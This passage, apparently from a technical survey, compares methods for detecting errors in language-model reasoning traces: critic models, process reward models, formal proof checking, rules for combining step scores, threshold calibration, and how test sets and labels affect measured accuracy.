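|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 15 | 63 | 39 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63 | 10 | 51 | 31 | 43.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 79 | 14 | 64 | 40 | 47.9 |

The best critics have mostly closed the gap on polished proofs, but not on raw traces. The best DeltaBench score rose by only 7 points in a year and a half, from 40.8% to 47.9%. Wang, Singh and colleagues attribute part of that increase to their prompt and their way of carrying errors forward. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are no longer the strongest models, so a current critic may score higher.

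DeltaBench's F1 also leaves out many false alarms, because it doesn't count flags after the last marked section. About half of GPT-5.4's flags came after that point. Of all its flags, only about one in six was on a marked section.

The labels may explain some of this. DeltaBench's scoring program counts a section as an error if annotators marked it as wrong or as not useful, so a critic that looks only for false statements loses points for accepting a true but pointless section. Marking a step as wrong because it relies on an earlier error fits Hard2Verify's labels but may produce false alarms on DeltaBench.

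Critics that miss many errors can improve by pooling their findings. On Hard2Verify, each copy of gpt-oss-120b found only 52% to 55% of the wrong steps, but about 85% of its flags were correct. Balanced F1 was at most 69% for a single copy, 80% when every step flagged by at least one copy counted, and 82% with discussion. A majority vote scored only 67% because it discards errors that only one copy noticed. On DeltaBench, pooling raised the share of marked sections found from just over 40% to 62%, but also raised the share of other sections flagged from about 22% to 38%.

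#### Predicting wrong answers from long traces

Wang, Singh and colleagues also tested whether critics can predict wrong final answers. They collected 1,920 traces from Nemotron 3 Super, an open reasoning model, on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The traces averaged 13,000 tokens, about three times as many as DeltaBench's. Four other open models examined the traces together and found at least one defect in 372 of the 384 with wrong answers (97%), but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%).

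Some of the 505 probably contain a wrong step, so not all of them are false alarms about the reasoning. The 97% may be inflated, though, because 254 of the defects were truncated or incomplete solutions, and a trace that stops before reaching an answer is easy to recognize.

Nemotron then retried the 877 flagged problems, on which its accuracy had been 57.6%. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when the model received the suspect step numbers and to 76.2% when it also received the explanation and severity for each step. The explanations therefore contained useful information, although some included the corrected value. A second attempt without feedback might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

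### Process reward models for reflective traces

Zou and colleagues trained their own process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM, on about 10,000 traces paired with the final responses. Each step's training score combines three measurements:

- how similar the step is to the corresponding step of the final response
- how sound GPT-4o judges the step to be
- how well the step follows from the one before it, judged by the similarity of their embeddings

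Only soundness measures correctness directly. A wrong step can closely resemble the wrong response it leads to. The formula also gives more weight to whichever measurement is highest. If similarity is 0.9, soundness 0.1 and coherence 0.5, the combined score is 0.60, while a plain average would be 0.50. A step that GPT-4o considers unsound can therefore still get a fairly good score.

Zou and colleagues report that ReasonFlux-PRM helps select training data and choose among several answers. These results don't show that it can locate errors.

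*AURORA* (2025) combined the judgements of several prompted language models, checked them against reference answers, and used them to train Universal-PRM-7B to judge whole traces.

Pandit and colleagues tested both models on Hard2Verify:

| Process reward model | Balanced F1, every step (%) | Balanced F1, first error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 22.4 | 28.7 |
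| Universal-PRM-7B | 60.3 | 26.0 |

Universal-PRM-7B was the best process reward model at judging single steps, but far behind GPT-5. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B did worse than the much larger Qwen model, which was trained on tidy solutions. The comparison puts both newer models at a disadvantage because Hard2Verify contains polished proofs instead of the traces they were meant for, and because Pandit and colleagues set the cut-offs by ProcessBench's procedure. Scoring the same models on DeltaBench without a cut-off would be a better test of whether training on traces helps.

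### What formal proof checking settles

In mathematics, a mechanical check can replace the verifier's judgement. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a compiler checks that every step follows from the premises by the language's rules. Lean would reject the argument that 97 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, since the argument doesn't rule out 7.

A valid proof shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, but someone still has to check that both match the original question. Suppose someone formalizes the hay problem as "find the weekly hay divided by 15". A program can verify the answer 33.6, but the farmer can't buy 33.6 bales. It would be worse to write "20 animals, all hens or cows" as 20 hens, 20 cows and 20 animals in total. These premises contradict each other, so a valid proof exists for any number of bales.

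The translator can also silently correct a mistake in the trace, in which case the compiler accepts an argument that the model never made, or it may introduce a mistake that makes the compiler reject a sound step. Formal checking is therefore better at establishing that an answer is right than at finding the wrong step in a trace.

*VeryTrace* (2026) translates traces into a form that a program can compile and combines this with other checks on each step. On ProcessBench's school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. That is a balanced F1 of 89%, slightly below the 93% that o1-mini reached on the same problems in 2024. Converting a trace into code evidently doesn't make the result as certain as a formal proof. Long traces also take more compute to verify, because the number of checks grows with the number of steps.

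Formalizing research mathematics has often taken experts months or years, partly because formal libraries lack many of the necessary definitions. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A language model rewrites a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and supporting argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it relies on are correct.

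In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. The checker caught the error because the module put the premise next to the argument that misused it.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs with either method, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof with modules. Barkallah and colleagues also tested both methods on 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, and both missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.

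For a third test, they used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Referees had identified 24 errors in the proofs. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in a single run with modules and 54% without, a difference of about three errors, at nearly the same precision. Both versions also had to check whether the proof addressed the assigned problem, since a proof can be valid in every step and still prove a different theorem.

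## Combining many scores into one verdict

Step probes, process reward models and claim checkers all produce a list of scores for each trace, but deciding whether to show an answer requires a single score and a threshold. An aggregation rule turns the list into that score, and changing the rule can change the verdict even when every step score stays the same.

In this section, a step's risk r is the detector's estimate of the chance that the step is wrong, p = 1 − r is the estimated chance that it is right, and n is the number of steps in a trace. Process reward models usually report p, so the step with the lowest score has the highest risk.

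| Rule | Risk of the whole trace | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | Every step matters equally. |
| Maximum risk (minimum score) | The highest r | One wrong step spoils the trace. |
| Product | 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | Every step must be right, and the errors are independent. |
| Geometric mean | 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | As for the product, but long and short traces should get comparable scores. |
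| Last step | rₙ | The last score already takes account of the earlier steps. |
| Worst window | The highest mean risk in any run of w neighbouring steps | An error disturbs several steps in a row. |
| Learned combination | A function fitted to labelled traces | New traces resemble the training traces. |

No rule for combining step scores has become standard. *TrajSelector* (2025) averages them, while *SCAN* (2025) uses the minimum in its main experiments. In one comparison, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* multiplies the scores of some process reward models and takes the minimum for others, so part of the difference between those models may come from the rules.

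### One bad step among many

Suppose a detector gives every sound step a risk of 0.1 and a bad step a risk of 0.9. The rules then score three traces as follows:

| Rule | 8 sound steps | 32 sound steps | 31 sound steps and a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Geometric mean | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Worst window of four steps | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Maximum risk | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
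| Product | 0.570 | 0.966 | 0.996 |
| Last step | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100, or 0.900 if the bad step comes last |

If one bad step scores 0.8 higher than a sound step would, it raises the mean of an n-step trace by only 0.8/n. That is 0.100 for 8 steps, 0.025 for 32 and 0.008 for 100. Ordinary variation can hide such small changes. If the scores of sound steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 32 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.018.

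The product has the opposite problem, because it falls with length even when every step is good. With p = 0.99 for each step, the product is 0.92 after 8 steps, 0.72 after 32 and 0.37 after 100. If one step of the 8-step trace is doubtful, at p = 0.8, that trace's product drops to 0.75, which still ranks it above the sound 32-step trace.

Taking the nth root gives the geometric mean, which removes this effect of length but brings back dilution. One step with p = 0.1 lowers the geometric mean from 0.99 to 0.74 in an 8-step trace, but only to 0.92 in a 32-step trace. The ordinary mean of p would fall even less in the longer trace, to 0.96.

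A product can look like a good detector simply because failed attempts tend to be long. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had GPT-5.1 state its confidence at every step of household, shopping and website tasks. He then replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, and finally used only the number of steps. These are the ranges of AUROC in percent over three ways of asking for confidence, with 100 tasks each:

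| Score | ALFWorld (household) | WebShop (shopping) | REAL (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 90–96 | 78–88 | 46–66 |
| Product of random numbers | 92–94 | 71–81 | 40–54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 96–99 | 74–84 | 38–53 |

On the household tasks, counting steps worked better than multiplying the model's confidences. (The printed formula is a geometric mean, but random numbers would barely track length under that formula, so the experiment probably used the plain product.)

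### False alarms accumulate with length

Maximum risk looks ideal in the example because all the sound steps score exactly 0.1. Real scores vary, so each additional sound step is another chance for a high score. If a detector wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, it flags a correct trace of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Steps | Correct traces flagged at f = 5% | f that keeps this at 5% |
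|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 0.64% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.32% |
| 32 | 81% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.08% |

Lowering f, the false alarm rate per step, means missing more errors. Lu and colleagues' best probe separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 93%. If the scores of right and wrong steps follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC catches about 67% of wrong steps at f = 5%, but only 19% at f = 0.16%. At the lower rate, it would still flag about two thirds of traces with five wrong steps, assuming its misses are independent, but it would usually miss a trace with only one.

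### When steps depend on each other

False alarms probably cluster, since some correct traces contain unusual notation or many suppositions. Suppose a detector flags 32% of the sound steps in a tenth of correct traces and 2% in the rest. The average is still 5%, but the detector flags 53% of correct 32-step traces, compared with 81% if false alarms were independent. If all the false alarms fell in the same 5% of traces, it would flag only those 5%. Whatever the dependence, the share of correct traces flagged can't exceed the number of steps times the false-alarm rate per step (n × f), so the limit of 0.16% for 32 steps is safe but often stricter than necessary.

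Dependence between steps also affects the product of their scores. For 32 steps with p = 0.99, the chance that all are right is 72% if errors are independent, but 99% if the steps are always right or wrong together. The second figure is the minimum score, so the product and the minimum correspond to two extremes of dependence. Multiplying also gives the exact probability for dependent steps if each p is the chance that the step is right given that all earlier steps are right, but few detectors learn to estimate that chance.

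If a detector flags inherited errors, one mistake counts several times. In the hay trace, steps 6, 7 and 8 all get a high risk, and taking the product counts that one slip as three separate mistakes. The mean also depends on when the slip happened. A slip in step 2 of a 32-step trace can raise the risk of 31 steps, but a slip in the last step raises the risk of only one.

A rule whose score can't recover after one high-risk step can wrongly flag traces that correct their own errors. In the hay trace, step 4 corrects step 3, but the maximum stays high and the product can't recover. On Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, even a perfect step detector combined with the maximum rule would flag 16% of the correct answers. Using the last step's score avoids this problem if that score reflects the correction. Lu and colleagues' whole-trace probe, a learned alternative, also avoids it because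 its score can fall again.

### Minimum, product and last step on the same scores

The best rule should also depend on what the step scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* argues that the minimum and the product are suited to scores that estimate whether each step is right. Scores learned from sampled continuations are instead successive forecasts of whether the final answer will be right. Multiplying them counts the same uncertainty more than once, and the last forecast uses the most information.

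The paper tests this with best-of-8 selection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each problem, and a process reward model picks the one with the best combined score. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right, averaged over seven question sets. A majority vote reached 66.2%, and always picking a correct solution when there was one would reach 74.7%.

| Process reward model | Training labels | Last step (%) | Product (%) | Minimum (%) |
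|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Sampled continuations | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Sampled continuations | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and a critic that agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
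| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a critic that agree | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

The last step worked best for only one of the table's four models trained on continuations, although the paper concludes that it works best for such models. The exceptions come largely from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on which the last step often did badly. On the other six sets, the last step was best for three of the four models. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the product had the best average across all seven sets for all four models, but by only 0.1 points for two of them.

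*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last step's score did poorly when the training labels came from humans and better when they came from sampled continuations, which supports the explanation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found only small differences between the last step's score and the product of the step scores, using its own process reward model. The last step averaged 40.7% accuracy and the product 40.6% for one solution-writing model, 24.7% and 23.7% for another, and both averaged 42.1% for a third.

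The gaps are small partly because different rules often use the same step's score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that for four of the models it examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Minimum and last-step scoring give those solutions the same score.

*Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for combining scores on problems with images. They included the geometric mean, the share of correct steps, the position of the first error divided by the number of steps, and a score that rewards unbroken runs of correct steps. The geometric mean was best or nearly best throughout, and the share of correct steps and the first-error position gave broadly similar results.

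These experiments understate a detector's problem. Best-of-8 compares solutions to the same problem, so difficulty is constant and lengths are often similar. A detector with one threshold has to apply it to traces from different problems, where a product of scores can penalize a longer trace for its length alone.

### Worst window against whole-trace average

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested the rules on real reasoning traces, using token probabilities instead of step scores. Their method, DeepConf, gives each token the confidence

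C = −(1/k) × Σ ln Pⱼ

where P₁ to Pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at that position. A higher value means more confidence, which may seem backwards. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give C = 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97, because the logarithm of the unlikely alternative dominates.

The simplest trace score is the mean of C over all tokens. Fu and colleagues worried that this mean would hide local breakdowns, so they also averaged C over overlapping windows of up to 2,048 tokens. One score is the lowest window average, another is the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, and a third is the mean of C over only the last part of the trace.

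They generated 4,096 traces per problem with each of five open reasoning models and repeatedly drew 512 of them. In the main comparison, they kept the most confident 10% of the 512 and let those traces vote on the answer, weighted by confidence. These are the average accuracies over 23 combinations of model and question set:

| Rule for scoring a trace | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No scores, plain majority vote | 83.0 |
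| First 10% of tokens | 81.9 |
| Mean of the whole trace | 83.9 |
| Mean of the lowest 10% of windows | 84.0 |
| Lowest window of 512 tokens | 83.5 |
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6 |

The lowest window's advantage over the mean comes from a single combination of model and problem set. When gpt-oss-120b was tested on HMMT25, a set of 30 competition problems, the mean scored 80.3% and the lowest window 92.0%. Both rules average 84.1% across the other 22 combinations. Across all 23, the lowest window scored higher than the mean in 11, lower in 10 and the same in two. With DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25, the mean scored 84.3% and the lowest window 79.0%.

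The results therefore don't show that the worst window is generally better than the mean. This may be because the score for a 2,048-token window is itself an average over many tokens, so a wrong calculation of 20 tokens makes up only 1% of it. Shorter windows did slightly worse, perhaps because their scores are noisier.

Low confidence is also an ambiguous sign of error. Fu and colleagues associate sharp drops in confidence with repeated words such as "wait" and "think again", and treat the drops as breakdowns. Von Recum and colleagues found that models often begin a recovery with the same kind of doubt, so the window with the lowest confidence may sometimes be where the model is correcting an error.

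Using the scores from the end of the trace did slightly better than the other rules, and using those from the beginning did worse than using no scores at all. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports a related pattern in *ProcessBench* solutions. The change in entropy at a single step was too noisy to show whether that step was right, but over the whole solution, entropy fell further in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

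### Learning the rule from labelled traces

A learned method of combining scores can identify which parts of a trace are informative. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the same token confidences that DeepConf uses. The network received up to 2,048 values from the end of each trace and a label for the final answer, but none of the text. The traces came from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

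NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than a plain average of the last tokens at every length tested on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. Extending the plain average beyond a moderate number of tokens often failed to improve the separation or made it worse, as dilution would. NeuralConf usually kept improving with more tokens. Short windows near the end of the trace were also more informative than windows further back.

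The better scores barely affected the choice of answers. With 128 traces per question, switching from majority voting to NeuralConf raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the gains amount to about two, one and two questions. Voting accuracy is therefore an insensitive measure for comparing rules, and this applies to DeepConf too.

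A learned rule can also fail outside its usual setting. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf did only modestly better than guessing for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although it did much better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Rules compared as detectors

In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared rules by AUROC across different tasks, which is closer to what a detector has to do. They studied agents that alternate between reasoning and running code. At each turn, the method samples alternative lines of reasoning and scores how much they branch. The table shows AUROCs, in percent, averaged over five sets of coding tasks.

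| Turns that count | Qwen3.5 models | Gemma 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 63.8 | 67.5 |
| Last turn | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| First 25% | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Last 25% | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Most uncertain 25% | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| All turns (mean) | 75.6 | 76.3 |

The mean was best and the last turn worst, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues' results might suggest. This may be because a mathematical trace ends with an answer, while an agent's last turn may only submit work that it finished earlier. Errors may also make many turns uncertain, which would make dilution less of a problem. The mean still scored 68% to 76% on the hardest tasks, which were real software bugs that took around 40 turns.

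Liang and colleagues recommend using the first turn's score instead of the mean because it needs samples from only one turn. They say the two perform comparably, but the first turn's score performed 9 to 12 points worse on average. For Qwen3.5 on one of the two bug-fixing sets, it was no better than guessing.

### Matching the rule to the error

The rule should follow from what the detector is supposed to find:

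| What counts as an error | Rule to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | The end of the trace, or a learned combination | A model can be confident in a wrong answer. |
| Any wrong step | Maximum risk, with a threshold that depends on length | It also flags errors that the model repaired. |
| First wrong step | The first step above the threshold | An early false alarm points to the wrong place. |
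| Wrong step that later steps rely on | Maximum risk among the steps that support the answer | It requires a reliable map of which steps those are. |
| Trace gone wrong as a whole | A running score that can fall again | It may react slowly to a new error. |

A softer option for the fourth target is to weight steps by their influence on the answer. RACE does this with attention weights, but they added less than one point on HotpotQA. The table has no row for multiplying the step probabilities because that suits only the narrow case where every step must be right and the probabilities are accurate. The mean is worth trying when errors spread across many steps, as they may in Liang and colleagues' agents.

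### A threshold that holds across lengths

As traces get longer, a fixed threshold can flag more or fewer of the correct ones, depending on the rule used to combine step scores. If steps are independent, a threshold on the maximum step risk that flags 5% of correct 16-step traces will flag 2.5% of correct 8-step traces and 19% of correct 64-step traces.

Averaging the step scores causes missed errors in long traces instead. If correct steps have a mean risk score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.158 flags 5% of correct 8-step traces. One bad step with a score of 0.9 raises the average of an 8-step trace above that threshold, but a 64-step trace needs five such steps.

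A tester can avoid both problems by calibrating on whole traces:

1. Collect traces from the model and the kind of task on which the detector will run, and label them by the chosen definition of error.
2. Combine the step scores with the chosen rule.
3. Group the correct traces by length, and set each group's threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Check the false alarms and the errors caught in each group, using traces that played no part in setting the thresholds.

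This procedure doesn't require steps to be independent, because the combined scores already reflect any dependence between them, but it does need a fair amount of data. With 100 correct traces in a group, an estimate of a 5% false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 traces.

The first stage matters as much as the grouping, because a threshold set on one kind of question can miss its target on another. In the TriviaQA tests by Bakman and colleagues, most methods missed by an average of more than 10 percentage points in at least one setting. The largest miss with Llama 3 was 30 points. It came from INSIDE, which compares the activations of several samples, when its threshold had been set on school mathematics questions.

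DeepConf sets a separate confidence threshold for each problem, based on 16 complete traces from the model. It then stops any later trace whose confidence in the current window drops below that threshold. With gpt-oss-120b on a 2025 mathematics competition, the stricter setting used 85% fewer tokens than voting with 512 traces, and accuracy was slightly higher (97.9% against 97.1%). The threshold adapts to difficulty and typical length, but it only compares traces for the same problem, so if all 16 are wrong, DeepConf still keeps the most confident of them.

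Setting the same false-alarm rate at every length also discards some information, because long traces are often more likely to be wrong than short ones. To use this information, a tester can fit a model that predicts errors from the combined step score and the number of steps as separate inputs. The tester can then remove the step score and measure how much accuracy the detector loses. Multiplying the step scores together would hide this loss, because the product also depends on the number of steps.

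## Building a test set that measures detection on traces

Setting a threshold and measuring an AUROC both require labelled traces. Whoever collects them has to choose the questions, the trace length, the labels, the share of errors and the metric. Any of these choices can raise or lower a detector's score even if the detector doesn't change.

### Where the questions and answers come from

The safest way to get test examples is to give the model questions and label what it writes. Many test sets instead pair each question with a right and a wrong answer prepared in advance, and a detector can then learn to tell the two apart by their wording.

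*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six test sets. In four of them, the prompt contains both prepared answers. On one of these four, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the answers gave an AUROC of 98%. DRIFT, a probe that uses changes in activations between layers, scored 96% on the prepared answers but only 62% on answers the model wrote itself. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the comparison uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have. The drop to 62% doesn't depend on that comparison, although part of it may occur because the model's own errors are harder to detect than those ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval.

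Fresh answers can still contain cues in their wording. On HaluBench, where models answered freely, the same comparison scored 77% and DRIFT 91%.

Inserted errors create a similar risk in traces. *ReasoningLens* (2026) built its test set by having GPT-5.4 remove traces that already contained errors, then rewrite passages in the rest to add errors of chosen types. This gives exact error locations and a good mix of errors, but a detector could succeed by recognizing GPT-5.4's wording inside another model's trace. To check for this, a tester can have GPT-5.4 rewrite other passages without changing their meaning and see whether the detector flags those too.

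*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the errors that models inserted into them. The dataset concentrates on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so it is less suited to testing how a detector handles harmless or repaired errors.

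Filtering can also distort a test. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected runs by agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as web search. They discarded every run on which four judging models fully agreed on whether and where an error occurred. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, so its 71% accuracy at recognizing hallucinated runs is probably lower than it would be on unfiltered runs.

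For DeltaBench, He et al. used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to be wrong before experts labelled them. This saves expert time, but any correct traces in the set are mostly ones the checks flagged. A false-alarm rate measured on them may not apply to ordinary correct traces.

TrajErrBench, the test set in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), contains only failed runs. It can therefore measure whether a detector finds the step that caused a failure, but not how often the detector raises an alarm on a successful run.

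### How long the traces are

| Test set | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Traces from three small models | 18 to 32 sentences on average |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Traces from five models | At most 2,048 tokens |
| DeltaBench | Traces from early reasoning models | 4,418 tokens on average, 13,246 at most |
| AgentHallu | Agent runs | 7.6 steps on average |
| TrajErrBench, tool use | Failed agent runs | 29.3 steps on average |
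| TrajErrBench, coding | Failed agent runs | 119.7 steps on average |

The step counts are only roughly comparable. In AgentHallu, a thought, an action and the tool's reply make up one step, while TrajErrBench may count them separately.

Current reasoning models can write far more than a cap of 2,048 tokens allows. By September 2025, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) had described hard prompts that took hundreds of thousands of tokens. The cap covers about 1% of a 200,000-token trace.

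A cap also changes which errors the test contains. Dropping unfinished traces, as in the RACE experiments, removes many of the hardest questions. If the tester keeps them and counts them as wrong, a detector can score well by flagging traces that have no answer.

Results on agents suggest that locating errors gets harder as runs get longer. In AgentHallu, GPT-5 identified the right step in 40.3% of hallucinated runs with up to 5 steps and in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with 5 steps but only 9% with 11.

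The drop is larger in TrajErrBench. Seven models that received the whole run and a simple instruction found the responsible step in 42% to 53% of the tool-use runs, but in only 7% to 17% of the coding runs. TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' own method, which tracks whether later steps repair each error, found it in 53% of the tool-use runs and 24% of the coding runs. The set has only 86 coding runs, so TrajDebug's lead over the best simple-instruction result on them is six runs.

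The labels also become less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the three annotators was 0.91 for tool use and 0.67 for coding. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes on long runs may therefore be cases where people disagree.

Finding the first error is especially sensitive to length. On the longest quarter of the runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error fell more than accuracy on single steps. One likely reason is that longer runs produce more false alarms, and a single false alarm before the first real error makes the detector pick the wrong step.

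A test can be too easy if errors usually occur at the same position. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI research agents, 68.1% of first errors were in the first tool call, so a detector that always named that call would score 68.1%. The paper attributes this partly to how the agents were set up. In TrajErrBench, errors tend to come in the middle or later, because agents gather information before they make important decisions. Testers should therefore report the score from always guessing the single best position on the same test set.

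No test set yet seems to have human step labels for reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens. The AIME traces that Wang, Singh and colleagues collected averaged 13,000 tokens, but only the final answers have reference labels. Labeling a random sample of steps from each trace would take less work, though annotators would still have to read much of the text before each sampled step. The sample would be enough to estimate an AUROC for single steps, but not to test whether a detector finds the first error.

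### How the labels change the score

| Label | What it records | Main weakness on traces |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Shared wording with a reference answer | It marks long correct answers as wrong. |
| Judging model | Whether an answer or step seems correct to another model | Its mistakes may match the detector's. |
| Human annotation | Whether an answer or step seems correct to a person | It is expensive, and people disagree about exact steps. |
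| Final-answer label | Whether the last answer matches the reference | It leaves every step unlabelled. |

#### Text overlap

ROUGE-L, the usual overlap measure, penalizes extra words. If a correct answer contains the whole reference, its score is 2m / (m + n), where m is the number of words in the reference and n the number in the answer. If the reference is "The Guns of Navarone", a 30-word answer that contains the title scores 8 / 34 = 0.24, below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the rule labels it wrong. With this reference, the rule rejects every correct answer longer than 22 words. Overlap labels are therefore useless for a whole trace unless the tester first extracts the final answer.

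These labels can make detectors look much better than they are. In the clearest case from *The Illusion of Progress*, a perplexity detector's AUROC fell from 85% to 58% when a judging model supplied the labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the loss is 27 points, or 31% of the original score. For the same model and questions, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 87% to 67%. But the AUROC of length-normalized entropy, which averages uncertainty over the tokens of several samples, rose by 5 to 8 points on all three question sets with Llama 3.1.

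The judging model agreed with human labels more closely than ROUGE-L did, with an F1 score of 83% compared with 57% on 200 answers that three people checked. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

#### Random mistakes and shared bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some label errors do more damage than others. Mistakes that have nothing to do with the detector's scores only pull its AUROC towards 50%. Suppose a share α of the outputs labelled wrong are really right, and a share β of those labelled right are really wrong. If A is the true AUROC, the measured one is

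½ + (1 − α − β)(A − ½)

With A = 90%, α = 15% and β = 5%, the measured AUROC is 82%. Every detector loses accuracy in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

Labeling errors that correlate with a detector's scores can change how detectors rank. Suppose a test has 100 long and 100 short answers, and half of each group are correct. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 50%. If the labels mark 20 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong, the detector's measured AUROC rises to 60%.

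Santilli and colleagues found this pattern with eight detection methods, four models and four question sets. Detectors that only measured length were competitive under labels based on overlap or embeddings, but ranked last under labels from judging models. The judging models' labels also matched those of four annotators most closely on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judging model against human labels before using it on a new task. A judging model that is also part of the detector could make the same mistakes in both roles.

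#### A judge that knows the answer

Many testers show the judging model the correct answer, which helps it judge the final answer but can also influence its step labels. Lu and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide whether each final answer was correct, then gave it this verdict while it labelled the steps. If the answer was wrong, they told Claude to find where the reasoning failed. A judge working this way may find fault with a sound step, or overlook an error in a trace that ends correctly.

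They also discarded traces whose final whole-trace label didn't match the answer, and traces that switched between right and wrong without a suitable step to explain the change. After all filtering, about 2,500 of 3,400 Llama traces and 2,800 of 3,500 DeepSeek traces remained. The filtering removes some labelling mistakes, but it also removes cases where reasoning quality and answer correctness really differ, which are the cases that would show which of the two a detector measures.

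Experts reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. For the DeepSeek model, labeling every step correct would match 86% of Claude's labels, so overall agreement is a weak test of whether the judge can recognize errors.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely a trace label can track whether the final answer is correct. GPT-4o was given the correct answers and marked which behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 traces from 15 small models. One behaviour was "confidence calibration", where the model's stated certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Among text-only models, 99.6% of the traces with this mark had correct answers, compared with 20.0% of the others. The paper argues that the mark tracks the quality of the reasoning, because it rarely appeared on lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also labelled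 the lucky guesses, again with access to the correct answers.

A tester can measure this influence by having the judge relabel some traces without the answer. If many step labels change, the answer was affecting them.

#### People and final answers

Yeadon and colleagues reduced this influence by asking annotators two separate questions: whether the final answer was right, and where the first error was, if any. The instructions covered a difficult case in which a trace contains a misreading in step 2, with a height of R taken as 2R, and an unrelated mistake in step 7 that determines the answer. Annotators had to mark step 2. Without such a rule, two careful people could choose different steps.

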